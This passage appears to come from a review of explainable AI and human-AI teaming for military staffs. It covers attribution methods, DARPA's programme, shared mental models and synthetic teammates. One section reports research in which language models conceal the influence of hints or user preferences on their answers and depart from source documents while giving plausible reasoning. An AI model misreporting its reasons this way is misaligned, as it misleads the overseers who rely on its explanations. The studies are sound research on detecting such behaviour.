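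These are reasons to measure trust, but they don't show that a design is better because operators trust it more. To judge a design, evaluators need the hit rate and the correct rejection rate, weighted by how serious each kind of error would be. Trust ratings can then help explain a bad score. If operators accept the harbour ranking in fog and report that they trust it, they probably need to learn what it leaves out. If they accept it but report that they don't trust it, the cause is more likely to be time pressure, workload or an order to follow the software, and a fuller explanation on the screen will not help.

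## Can explanations from machine-learning and language models be relied on?

In most of the experiments described so far, the software gave the true reasons for its advice, because researchers had written both the software and the display. Explanations from a neural network that labels drone video, or a language model that drafts a plan, may not be true. An operator can study one carefully and still be wrong about what produced the output.

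### Rules and networks

Early "expert systems", such as the 1970s medical program MYCIN, followed written rules and could print the ones they had used. A similar system for identifying military vehicles might contain the rule "if the vehicle has four axles and carries a long tube that can be raised, label it a missile launcher". The printout would show every rule behind the label, but would not necessarily be a good explanation. The National Academies report that such printouts improved users' trust and insight, but that long ones could contain more than people wanted to know, or reasoning they did not understand.

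A neural network has no such list of rules. It turns a picture into numbers and combines them through many layers, using millions of weights learned in training, to produce a score for each label. Software could print every multiplication, but an analyst would not find "tube" or "axle" in the printout. Researchers have therefore developed substitute explanations that approximate the network's behaviour in terms people can follow. *AI Enabling Technologies* (2019), a survey covering defence and intelligence uses, warned that such an explanation might not fully describe how the system reached its recommendation.

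### One picture, four explanations

Suppose a drone photographs a lorry with a long tube on its back, parked beside a wood. A network gives it a score of 0.90 for "missile launcher", and applies that label to anything above 0.50. To find out why, an engineer blanks out parts of the picture and runs the network again, with these invented results:

| Visible in the picture | Launcher score |
|---|---|
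| Lorry only | 0.10 |
| Lorry and trees | 0.30 |
| Lorry and tube | 0.40 |
| Lorry, tube and trees | 0.90 |

Feature attribution divides the credit for a score among parts of the input. The simplest method is to cover one part and see how far the score falls. Covering the tube lowers the score by 0.60, and covering the trees lowers it by 0.50. These drops total 1.10, although the tube and trees together add only 0.80, because each adds more when the other is present. A widely used method called SHAP avoids this double counting by adding the parts in every possible order and averaging what each contributes. The tube adds 0.30 if it comes before the trees and 0.60 if it comes after, so it gets 0.45, and the trees get 0.35. The trees in the background matter nearly as much as the tube, perhaps because launchers in the training pictures often stood near woods.

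Analysts often see such results as a heat map, with the important areas in bright colours. The map shows which parts of the image influenced the network's output but not how they led to it. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, recounts an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which two heat maps of the same dog photograph looked remarkably similar, although one showed the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute. A bright patch over the lorry's tube might look much the same if the network had labelled the lorry a crane.

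Explanation by example shows the analyst training pictures that the network treats as similar, perhaps three launchers, with three timber lorries for contrast. The analyst may notice that all the launchers stand beside trees, but the explanation does not identify this pattern.

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would have altered the label. Two such changes exist here, because removing either the tube or the trees lowers the score below 0.50. An analyst told only about the tube will be reassured and will not learn that the label also depends on the trees.

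The fourth substitute is a simpler model that approximates the network for pictures close to this one. Methods such as LIME make many altered copies of the picture, record the network's scores and fit an easily read formula to them. For the four scores above, the best-fitting sum is 0.025, plus 0.45 if the tube is visible, plus 0.35 if the trees are. It gives 0.825 for the full picture instead of 0.90, because a simple sum can't represent the extra effect of the tube and trees appearing together. The formula also can't be relied on for very different pictures, such as one of a lorry in snow.

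Given an afternoon, an engineer could find the problem with the trees using any of these methods, but an analyst with one minute and one heat map might well miss it.

### DARPA's programme, 2017 to 2021

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) did much to establish this field. It formulated its explainable AI programme in 2015 and funded research from 2017 to 2021 to help end users understand, trust and manage AI systems (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed questions a user should be able to answer, including why the system did something, why it didn't do something else, when it fails and how to correct an error. A heat map of one picture can help a user answer the first question, but finding out when the system fails requires looking at many pictures.

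*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes how some teams changed neural networks to learn features that were easier to explain. Others used models with a more readable structure, or built a second model to approximate the original without using its internal workings. A separate team worked on the psychology of explanation, and the evaluations measured users' understanding, trust and task performance.

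By 2021 the programme's user studies had involved about 12,700 people, 1,900 of them supervised by researchers. Turek reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that people preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help. The effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations were more helpful when the AI system was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases.

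That last lesson is more hopeful than the results of the vehicle experiments, in which fuller displays often had no effect on whether people rejected wrong advice. Turek's summary has no rates to compare with theirs. The type of error may explain the difference, since a heat map centred on trees is easier to spot at a glance than a wrong fuel calculation.

Several of the programme's more concrete successes helped developers rather than operators. A person with an explanation tool was better at finding sabotaged image classifiers than the automated systems of September 2020. Another technique used explanation methods to check whether a classifier was relying on the right parts of a picture, and raised accuracy at distinguishing similar types of aircraft from 87.5 to 88.9 percent. Among end users, radiologists who saw examples chosen to explain an algorithm's diagnoses of collapsed lung could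 predict those diagnoses better than the condition itself, which is a good sign that they had learned about the algorithm and not just the condition.

The lesson about difficulty also fits the experiments in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues. Participants viewed simulated battlefield scenes, with or without AI labels, and decided whether to shoot. The labels had no significant effect in simple scenes, where people were confident in what they saw. The experiments tested labels, not explanations, but people who don't need a label have even less use for an explanation.

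DARPA's testing with people was unusual. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) examined 18,254 papers and found that only 126, or 0.7 percent, had tested explainability with people. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the researchers work, they filtered the papers by keyword and read only the remaining ones by hand. They may have missed some, but the true share is probably still small.

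### When the reasons are more generated text

Staffs increasingly use language models, which can summarise intelligence reports and draft courses of action. *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) describes users refining a model's proposed plans by talking with it. An officer can ask such a model why it recommends a plan and will get a fluent answer.

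A language model produces text by predicting each piece from everything before it. When an officer asks for the reasons behind a plan the model has produced, it generates the explanation in the same way, from text that now includes the plan. Nothing in this procedure requires it to use a record of the computation that produced the plan. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. Asking the same question again can also produce a different answer and a different explanation.

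Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is more likely to give the real reason for the answer than an explanation written afterwards, because the model uses it as input when producing the answer. A chain of thought is "faithful" if it reflects what drove the answer. To test this, researchers deliberately introduce something that influences the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

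Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, another AI model judged whether its reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7 percent of 10,276 such cases. The rate was 79.4 percent for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, 53.9 percent for the professor's opinion and 35.5 percent for a claim that the model had given that answer before. This should concern military staffs whose senior officers mention a preferred plan before asking a model for advice, because the preference could influence the answer without being acknowledged in the reasoning.

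These rates depend on how the hints are worded and who scores the cases. A second method of scoring the same cases gave 82.6 percent. Young found 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, whereas Anthropic had reported 39 percent for the same model and 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a 2025 experiment. Young's more explicit hints probably explain part of the difference.

Officers are also more likely to read the answer than the reasoning behind it. Young searched both for words connected with the hint, a cruder measure than the AI judge:

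| Model | Reasoning acknowledges hint (AI judge) | Hint words in reasoning | Hint words in answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (newer) | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

Across the 12 models, hint words appeared in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning and 28.6 percent of the answers. The newer DeepSeek model acknowledged hints more often in its reasoning than the older one did, but almost never in its answers. If a command post's software hides the reasoning to save space, users may lose the only visible evidence that a hint influenced the answer.

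### Influences that arrive in documents

A language model in military use will encounter most of the influences on its answers in the files it retrieves. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 open-weight models on 5,000 prompts containing clues to a user's preferences, for instance in politics or ethics. The clue appeared either in the user's message or in a software tool's output, and it was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

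Among answers that matched the preference, the researchers counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded this less often when the clue came through the tool than when the same wording came in the message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also disclosed tailoring less often when the clue was in raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between tool and message.

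If the harbour staff's model searched old emails and found that the commander dislikes using the uncrewed boat, it might recommend Drone 1 and give only speed as the reason. The commander would take this for independent advice, even though it partly reflects the commander's own opinion. It is unknown how often this would happen on a staff, because the experiment used questions of opinion rather than military plans.

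*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined cases in which a model departs from source documents it should follow, a failure that matters for intelligence summaries. When GPT-4o did this, its reasoning most often discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the departure. Claude Sonnet's reasoning looked responsible, but the model had made a judgement about safety instead of following the source, and a reader who had not seen the original instruction could not have noticed. DeepSeek-V3 was the most faithful of the three, in 81.3 percent of cases.

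Other experiments suggest that a model may be inclined to an answer before it writes any reasoning. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes work by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who predicted from a model's internal activity whether it would use a planted hint. Their predictions, made before the model had written any reasoning, were as good as those of a language model that read all of it. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that most models, when they reached opposite conclusions on the same question, gave much the same step-by-step reasoning and changed only the final attribution. GPT-4o was an exception. Persuasive reasoning is therefore weak evidence of how a model reached its answer, although an early inclination doesn't prove that the written reasons are false, since a person can also sense an answer before working it out.

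### What stated reasons are still good for

Imperfect explanations can still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar question. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about matters such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

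gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer correctly predicts 80 percent of a model's answers without explanations and 86 percent with them, the explanations have removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30 percent. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about it that other models lack.

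Explanations misled every observer in 7.7 percent of cases for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men, so the principle it had given did not govern its choice. The observers were language models, so the experiment doesn't show how much the explanations would help a human reader.

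Newer models do somewhat better on some of these tests. In Young's experiment, the newer model acknowledged hints more often in both families where older and newer models could be compared. Mayne and colleagues found fewer highly misleading explanations in frontier models than in the smallest open ones, but no clear trend with size among proprietary models. The large 2026 models that Gema and colleagues tested still disclosed less when a clue came through a tool. None of these experiments covered the strongest proprietary models of late 2026, whose rates could be better or worse.

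### Better than either alone?

Even a faithful explanation is of little use in a decision unless it helps people and software do better together than the better of the two would do alone. When there are two options, the pair's accuracy depends on p, the share of advice that is right:

accuracy of the pair = p × hit rate + (1 − p) × correct rejection rate

The pair therefore outperforms the software only if

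correct rejection rate ÷ (1 − hit rate) > p ÷ (1 − p)

If the software is right 75 percent of the time, people must reject wrong advice at more than three times the rate at which they reject right advice. If it is right 90 percent of the time, they must do so at more than nine times the rate.

In Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's vehicle experiment, students with the fuller display rejected wrong advice at about eight times the rate at which they rejected right advice. They outperformed both the Recommender and their own unaided practice. But if the advice had been right 90 percent of the time, the same rejection rates would have given an accuracy of about 89 percent, slightly below the 90 percent they would have achieved by accepting all of it.

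In the first convoy experiment, the group that saw RoboLeader's reasons made the right choice on about 88 percent of its suggestions, compared with 77 percent for the group that saw none. RoboLeader itself was right 67 percent of the time. Nobody chose routes without its advice, so the experiment did not test whether people using RoboLeader also did better than people working alone.

These successes may not be typical. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review, reports that people and AI systems together tend to do worse than the AI system alone at judgements and decisions, but gain from working together when they create content. The inequality suggests that the losses arise partly because better software leaves people fewer errors to catch and more right answers to overrule by mistake. Drafting a course of action is partly content creation, so staffs may gain there even if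 they do worse when choosing between finished plans.

An explanation can also raise the combined accuracy of an operator and software simply by persuading the operator to agree more often. Suppose the software is right 90 percent of the time, and the operator accepts 80 percent of its right advice and rejects 60 percent of its wrong advice. Together they are right 78 percent of the time. If an explanation persuades the operator to accept 95 percent of the right advice but reject only 30 percent of the wrong advice, their accuracy rises to 88.5 percent. An evaluator who compared only these two scores would consider the explanation a success, although the operator now catches half as many errors and the pair is still less accurate than the software alone.

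### Do commanders need explanations or tested reliability?

If explanations are hard to trust and often help little, commanders might do better to rely on systems whose behaviour they know from testing and experience. The philosopher Nathan Wood made this case in 2024, in an argument with roughly these steps:

1. To use a system responsibly, soldiers must know when it will work and when it won't. They need not know why. Armed forces have long used missiles that home in on radar on this basis.
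2. People can learn to predict an opaque system by training closely with it, much as handlers learn to work with military animals.
3. Explanations add little during use. If nobody supervises the system, nobody reads them. If somebody does, short explanations omit subtle factors, and full ones demand too much time and expertise.
4. Explanations can do harm by suggesting that anyone can operate the system, or that training on one system is enough for another.
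5. Armed forces should therefore put close training of people with particular systems ahead of explanation, which mainly helps designers and troubleshooters.

Wood assumes that the system does not learn while in use and that its owners are trying to obey the laws of war.

DARPA's findings on the effort of interpreting explanations support the third step, and its successes with developers fit the conclusion. The argument's weak point is its sharp distinction between predicting a system and explaining it. Mayne and colleagues measured explanations by how well they help an observer predict a model's behaviour, and found that they improved prediction for every model. If human readers benefit too, explanations are one way to acquire the familiarity that Wood wants, and a quicker one than months of training. The comparison with animals also fits software poorly in one respect, because an update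 can change a system's behaviour overnight.

Critics also object that test results do not carry over to new conditions. Suppose the launcher network makes no mistakes in 300 trials in wooded country. If its true error rate there were 1 percent, it would have only a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes, so the rate is probably lower. But the trials provide almost no evidence about its error rate in a desert. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) points out that nobody can test such models exhaustively, that small changes in input may produce chaotic changes in output, and that failures are harder to diagnose without explanations.

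Wood accepts that no training covers every situation, but replies that the same is true of soldiers. He also wants explanations for engineers, who could discover the network's reliance on trees before the army moved. This makes the disagreement narrower than it looks. Commanders need to know that the network relies on trees, but they could learn this from a sentence in a briefing, without a heat map for every lorry.

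The other objection is that responsibility requires reasons. A commander who orders a strike must weigh the expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians, and "the system is usually right" doesn't explain why this lorry should be hit today. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) supports this objection with the example of a system that could reliably find and hit vehicles without ever taking account of nearby civilians. Wood still holds that responsibility can rest with a human "handler" who knows the system well. *Through a Glass, Darkly* reports that commitments to have commanders understand their AI systems are already under strain in Ukraine and Gaza, partly because guidelines do not make clear how much understanding commanders need.

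I would separate two kinds of reason here, since the critics are right about only one of them.

The reasons a commander must give for a strike are mostly about the target: what shows that a lorry is a launcher, how old that evidence is and who is nearby. Images and reports can supply these reasons without explaining a neural network's weights. A language model's stated reasons can't replace this evidence, but they can direct an officer to it. An officer who reads "launcher seen at 06:00, drone report 14" can open report 14 and check the claim, whether or not that report determined the model's answer.

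## How can people and an AI system come to share a mental model?

A staff that checked everything its members told each other would get little else done. Experienced crews can check less, because each member predicts much of what the others will do and need. In 1990 the psychologists Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas, who both worked at a US Navy training centre, applied the idea of a mental model to teams to explain how expert crews coordinate smoothly while saying very little. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas used the idea to explain how a crew keeps up with a changing situation in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, and derived training methods from it.

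### What a crew has to share

In 1993 Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Sharolyn Converse proposed that a team works best when its members share four models. The harbour examples are invented.

| Model | What it covers | Example from the harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The technology and how it works | The ranking uses time, distance and fuel |
| Task | Procedures, strategies, conditions and what may go wrong | Identify craft before the main channel, without disturbing fishing boats |
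| Team interaction | Roles, responsibilities and who tells whom what | The weather officer phones the operator about fog |
| Team | Teammates' knowledge, skills, strengths and weaknesses | The operator has never steered the boat at night |

Later researchers usually combine the first two models as "taskwork" and the last two as "teamwork". Tong restates the models as questions for a human-AI team, such as what the person and the AI system are each good at.

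Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000), in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, tested the theory on 56 pairs of students who flew missions in a combat simulator on a personal computer. Pairs with more similar models of the task or the team coordinated, cooperated and communicated better, and this accounted for the whole link between similar models and good performance. If the same holds for software, stored knowledge about the crew will help only when it changes what the software sends or does.

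A later laboratory study by the same group found the benefit for taskwork models but not for teamwork models. Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, studied 71 combat teams of the Singapore Army, each with seven or eight soldiers and a leader. They measured the soldiers' models ten weeks after the teams formed, and three weeks later assessors scored each team on six military tasks. Teams with more similar models scored higher, for both taskwork and teamwork models. The army had assigned soldiers to teams at random, but the researchers could not control how similar a team's models became, so early success may have produced some of the similarity.

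### How researchers measure a mental model

Lim and Klein used relatedness ratings, the method behind much of this evidence. Each soldier read 14 statements about tasks and equipment and rated how closely each of the 91 possible pairs was connected, on a scale from 1 to 7. They did the same for another 91 pairs about teamwork. A program called Pathfinder then turned each soldier's ratings into a network, leaving out the direct link between two statements when a chain of stronger links already joined them.

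Researchers can then compare two people's networks by counting the links they share. If one member of a drone crew links "good photo" to altitude, zoom and speed, and another links it to altitude, zoom and fuel, they share two of the four different links, a similarity of 50 percent.

In concept mapping, people arrange actions in a diagram or sequence, which shows who they think does what, and when. In prediction tests, they say what will happen next or what a teammate will do. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews et al., 2022), a review, gives the example of asking a pilot and co-pilot what air traffic control will tell them next. Matching answers suggest that their mental models match, but a mismatch is harder to interpret because one of them may have missed a radio call, which is a lapse in situation awareness rather than a difference in mental models.

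How researchers measure shared mental models affects what they find. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, pooled 23 studies of 1,511 groups. Teams with more similar models tended to perform better whichever method researchers used, but similarity predicted how well members worked together only when the method captured how ideas connect. Similarity measured with ordinary rating scales, which ask how far someone agrees with a statement, did not predict this. Andrews and colleagues also point out that asking an operator how trustworthy an AI system is may make the operator more sceptical of it.

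### Agreeing on the wrong model

Similarity measures whether members agree with each other, and accuracy measures whether they are right. Suppose the harbour operator and the weather officer answer four questions about the software:

| Question | Correct answer | Operator | Weather officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ranking count fuel? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the ranking count weather? | No | Yes | Yes |
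| Does Drone 1 turn back by itself at its fuel reserve? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the ranking change if a vehicle develops a fault? | No | Yes | Yes |

The weather officer's and the operator's mental models are 100 percent similar, but each is 50 percent accurate. When the fog forecast arrives, the weather officer does not phone the operator, because both assume that the ranking accounts for weather. The operator accepts Drone 1 for the same reason. If the weather officer had known that the ranking ignores weather, the similarity would have fallen to 75 percent, but the officer would probably have phoned the operator.

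The evidence on whether accurate mental models improve team performance is mixed. Lim and Klein found that teams performed better when their models were closer to those of three experienced army captains. Of three earlier studies they describe, one found that accuracy helped and one found no significant effect. The third found no effect of accuracy by itself, but teams did best when they shared high-quality models of teamwork. One difficulty is deciding what counts as accurate. Lim and Klein used the average of the three captains' ratings as the standard, but the captains agreed only moderately on teamwork, with an average similarity of 0.59.

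Not every team member needs to know everything. The weather officer, for example, does not need to know how to steer the boat. Nancy Cooke, a psychologist who studies command-and-control crews, has proposed scoring members separately on their knowledge of their own roles and of each other's roles, and checking that at least one person knows each important fact. She found that teams often learn more about each other's roles over time, and that this is associated with better performance.

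### What "shared" means when one member is a machine

Software can produce expectations about a task and the people doing it, although it has no mental model in the human sense. Andrews and colleagues apply the term "mental model" to whatever produces those expectations. On their account, the person and the AI system each have a model of the task and of the other. The shared mental model consists of the parts that lead both to the same predictions.

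The operator and the software can each have a reasonable model of the other, and the two models can still be incompatible. Suppose the harbour software displays a fog warning unless its log shows that the operator has opened the weather page. The operator opens that page out of habit at the start of every shift and relies on the software to flag anything important. The software omits the warning because it estimates that the operator has seen the forecast, while the operator expects a warning if there is fog, so the fog can go unnoticed.

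Andrews and colleagues identify several ways in which human-AI teams differ from human teams. An AI system built for one job usually has no model of its users. Much of its behaviour is fixed, so the person has to do most of the adapting. Where the behaviour is fixed, the person's expectations of the software are either right or wrong, so it makes little sense to ask how similar the person's model is to the system's.

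Shared mental models are also hard to measure. A person can fill in 91 ratings, but most software of the time could not, and Andrews and colleagues knew of no study that had measured the mental models of both the human and the AI in a team. They also found no formulation of shared mental models that anyone had quantitatively linked to better team performance. Some researchers had described an individual robot as having a "shared" mental model without comparing that model with what its human partner knew.

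Language models can answer a questionnaire, but their answers, like their explanations, may not match their behaviour. Prediction tests avoid this problem. Researchers could ask the operator to predict which vehicle the software will recommend in fog, ask the software to predict whether the operator will accept the recommendation, and compare both predictions with what happens.

In *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2022) tried to improve people's side of the shared mental model without explaining the software. Their 90 online participants commanded a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe. A computer then gave its own judgment, and participants could change their decision. Some participants saw the satellite positions, dust storms and entry angle behind the landing plan before they saw charts of the planned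 flight, while others saw only the charts.

Before seeing the computer's verdict, participants who lacked the background information tended to agree with it 60 to 85 percent of the time, and those who had the information 80 to 95 percent. Once they had seen the verdict, agreement rose to about 90 percent in every group. Because the computer was always right, nobody could have relied on it wrongly, so the results don't support Srivastava and colleagues' conclusion that the information reduced over-reliance. The experiment does show that people more often reach the software's answer by themselves when they see the situation it is working from. If the software made errors, they could compare its advice with their own answer.

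### Giving software a model of the person

Engineers can build the machine's model of the person in several ways. Some systems estimate workload from heart rate or from how well the person keeps up with a simple side task. Another method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's goals from their behaviour. If the harbour operator repeatedly sends the slower boat when fishing vessels are near, the program infers that the operator wants to avoid disturbing them and can adjust its predictions. The inference may be wrong, since the operator might just be saving the drones' batteries.

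A more ambitious approach copies what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes. In the standard test, children hear that Sally put a marble in one place and that Anne moved it while Sally was away. A child who predicts that Sally will look in the old place understands that people act on their own beliefs, even false ones. Williams, Fiore and Jentsch (2022), in *Supporting Artificial Social Intelligence With Theory of Mind*, argue that software needs an artificial version of this ability to work well with people. In the harbour, a program with a record of who had seen what could detect that the fog forecast arrived at 13:50, after the operator last opened the weather page at 13:30. It would infer that the operator still expects clear air, and send the forecast.

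Williams and colleagues propose an approach but report no experiment. Andrews and colleagues report that older programs of this kind, built from logical rules, had some success at predicting behaviour but broke down easily and did not scale to larger problems.

In Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), a programme DARPA announced in 2019, volunteers carried out rescue missions in a version of the video game Minecraft while software tried to infer what they knew and intended. In later experiments, the software also advised the teams. Such inference is easier in a game, which can log every movement and everything on each player's screen. In a command post, officers learn things from phone calls, paper maps and conversations in the corridor, so software there would have a much less complete record of who knows what.

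### A synthetic pilot in a crew of three

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) provides some of the most detailed evidence on how software communicates inside a team. Its simulated drone had a crew of three who could communicate only by text chat. For each target, the navigator told the pilot about the next waypoint, the pilot and photographer agreed on a height and speed, and the photographer reported whether the picture was good. A crew that sent these messages late or out of order could miss the target.

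In the main experiment, 30 crews flew up to five missions of 40 minutes each. Ten crews had a software pilot, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory had built on ACT-R, a computer model of human memory and skill. Another ten had an inexperienced human pilot. The last ten had an experimenter as pilot, who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moment.

| Average | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
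|---|---|---|---|
| Team's mission score (maximum 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 764 | 854 |
| Status updates volunteered | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Crews with software and crews with novices did not differ significantly in mission score, but the crews with software took longer on each target. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) reports the same two findings.

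Cooke and colleagues attribute the slower work to how the crews shared information. They distinguish "pushing" information (sending it unasked) from "pulling" it (asking for it). *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (2021), a review, notes that effective teams push more than they pull, which suggests that members anticipate what the others need. Crews with the software pilot volunteered the fewest status updates and had to repeat requests most often.

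Cooke and colleagues' counts suggest that crews with the software pilot both asked for and volunteered less information than crews with a novice pilot, although the paper describes them as asking ("pulling") more than they volunteered ("pushing"). Crews with a novice pilot asked about each other's status 14.2 times in the first mission and 7.4 times in the fifth, as they learned what to expect. Crews with the software pilot asked 5.5 times in the first and 5.8 times in the fifth, and did not develop the habits that let the other crews ask less.

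Only the expert's crews improved their mission scores with practice, while the scores of the crews with software fell between the first mission and the last. Because the expert worked from a script, some of this benefit may not require a rich model of one's crewmates. A program that sent the right fact at the right point in the sequence could reproduce that part. The expert was also a better pilot than the novices, so the script does not account for all of the benefit.

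The experimenters also tested how well crews recovered from "roadblocks", such as a new target introduced in the middle of a mission. The expert's crews had about four times the odds of overcoming a roadblock as the novices' crews, and about seven times the odds of the crews with software. The difference between the novices' crews and the crews with software was not statistically significant.

The software pilot also caused some failures. In four missions it stopped interacting with its crewmates, although they had written to it clearly and on time. The researchers filled in those four scores with statistical estimates, so the average of 293 does not fully reflect the failure that would worry a commander most. The human crewmates had also received message templates, because the software could not handle ordinary variation in wording. Language models handle free wording far better, but designers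 still have to decide when software should send a message that nobody has requested.

People may also share less information with software when things go wrong. In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate* (Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, 2021), two participants flew routine and degraded missions with a third crew member, which they believed was an AI system but was played by a person. Under degraded conditions, the two participants volunteered more information to each other and trusted each other more, but communication and trust between them and the supposed AI system fell. The experiment can't establish whether the participants shared less because they trusted it less, but the effect would be that software receives less information during a failure.

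Cooke concludes more broadly from this work that a team's thinking consists of its interaction, and that interaction matters more to results than what each member knows. Mathieu and colleagues' finding is compatible with this view, since similar models helped their pairs only by improving how the pairs worked together. But it is also compatible with the older theory that good interaction comes from shared knowledge. Cooke's approach is more practical for a staff that wants to check its own team, because chat logs already exist and few officers would complete 91 ratings during an operation.

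### Newer models, with and without people

Several recent proposals simulate the human as well as the machine. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, describe a planner and an AI system that learn from each other. Their model tracks six quantities: the person's expertise, the AI system's competence, their shared situation awareness, trust, the authority given to the AI system, and the person's workload. Shared awareness changes over time according to

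change in shared awareness = γ₁ × synchronisation − γ₂ × observation gap

Synchronisation means the updates and displays of intent that bring the human's and the AI's mental models closer together. The observation gap is the information that only one side can see. γ₁ and γ₂ are the weights of these two terms.

Maathuis and Cools use the model to simulate an hour of planning for a cyberattack on a city's air defences, which might also cut off hospitals. The human and AI teammates have to judge whether the harm to civilians would be out of proportion to the military gain. For half an hour, expertise, competence and shared awareness rise together. Then trust collapses because conditions are so uncertain, and the AI system loses its authority. No real people took part, and the collapse follows from the equations and starting values that Maathuis and Cools chose. It is therefore an untested prediction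 and gives no evidence that real planners would behave this way. In *DASH*, Wan, Yoon and colleagues (2025) report 25 percent better mission success with a shared mental model, but their human analyst was also simulated.

Studies with people have been less encouraging. Maathuis and Cools cite an experiment with a rescue robot in which structured learning together could improve people's understanding of the robot but did not necessarily improve the team's performance. *When robots reshape teams* (2026) describes search teams in which two participants worked with a navigator, either a human or an experimenter-controlled robot. The navigator gave directions only when asked for suggestions. This made the human and the robot comparable, but it also prevented them from volunteering information, which the synthetic pilot did not do well enough.

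### Is "teammate" the wrong word?

All of this research treats software as a possible teammate, so Shneiderman's objection to the word "teammate" applies to it. If people expect a teammate to notice their confusion or speak up about fog, they may stop doing so themselves. In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022), participants worked with four simulated drones that identified soldiers as friendly or enemy. One form of advice read "Maverick thinks this is a FRIENDLY". A person who thinks something can usually give reasons and reconsider them, but the operator can't tell from this message whether Maverick can.

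In another of Cooke and colleagues' experiments, all 20 crews had a human pilot, but in half of them the experimenters told the other two members that the pilot was software. The two groups of crews performed equally well. Members who were told the pilot was software rated it a better team member and were more eager to work with it again. They also sent it more suggestions (696 against 511), though the difference was not statistically significant. Most of them said afterwards that they had suspected the pilot was human, but they had been asked a leading question.

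So people judged similar work differently because of what they had heard about who was doing it. This supports the critics' concern, but only indirectly, because the experiment compared "synthetic" with "human", not "teammate" with "tool".

In reply, the National Academies committee cites the 2021 collapse of an apartment building in Surfside, Florida. Rescuers there worked with search dogs and drones, and nobody expected a dog to search the way a person does. The committee adds that more capable technology needs more coordination, and that designers who think in terms of a team have to work out what each member needs from the others. It also holds that people remain legally and morally accountable for their actions, and that they work better when they stay engaged.

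The reply is persuasive about design, since designers who thought of the synthetic pilot only as a tool might have tested how well it flew and never counted its messages. It is less persuasive about the people who use the software. A handler is unlikely to mistake a dog for a colleague who has understood the plan, because a dog does not write sentences, but people are more likely to make that mistake with software that writes fluently. The word can also blur responsibility, since an order that assigns a check to "the team" does not specify which person will do it.

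Designers can keep the idea of a team without showing operators the word. Maverick's message could read "Image classified as friendly, score 0.62", and the mission order could name the officer who has to confirm the classification.

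## Do the laboratory findings hold for military staffs in exercises and operations?

The officer named in a mission order will at some point go off shift, and the person who takes over may have three AI tools open and a general waiting for an answer. The experiments described so far left out nearly all of these conditions. Most tested one person at a time, often a student, who worked with one program for a few hours at most.

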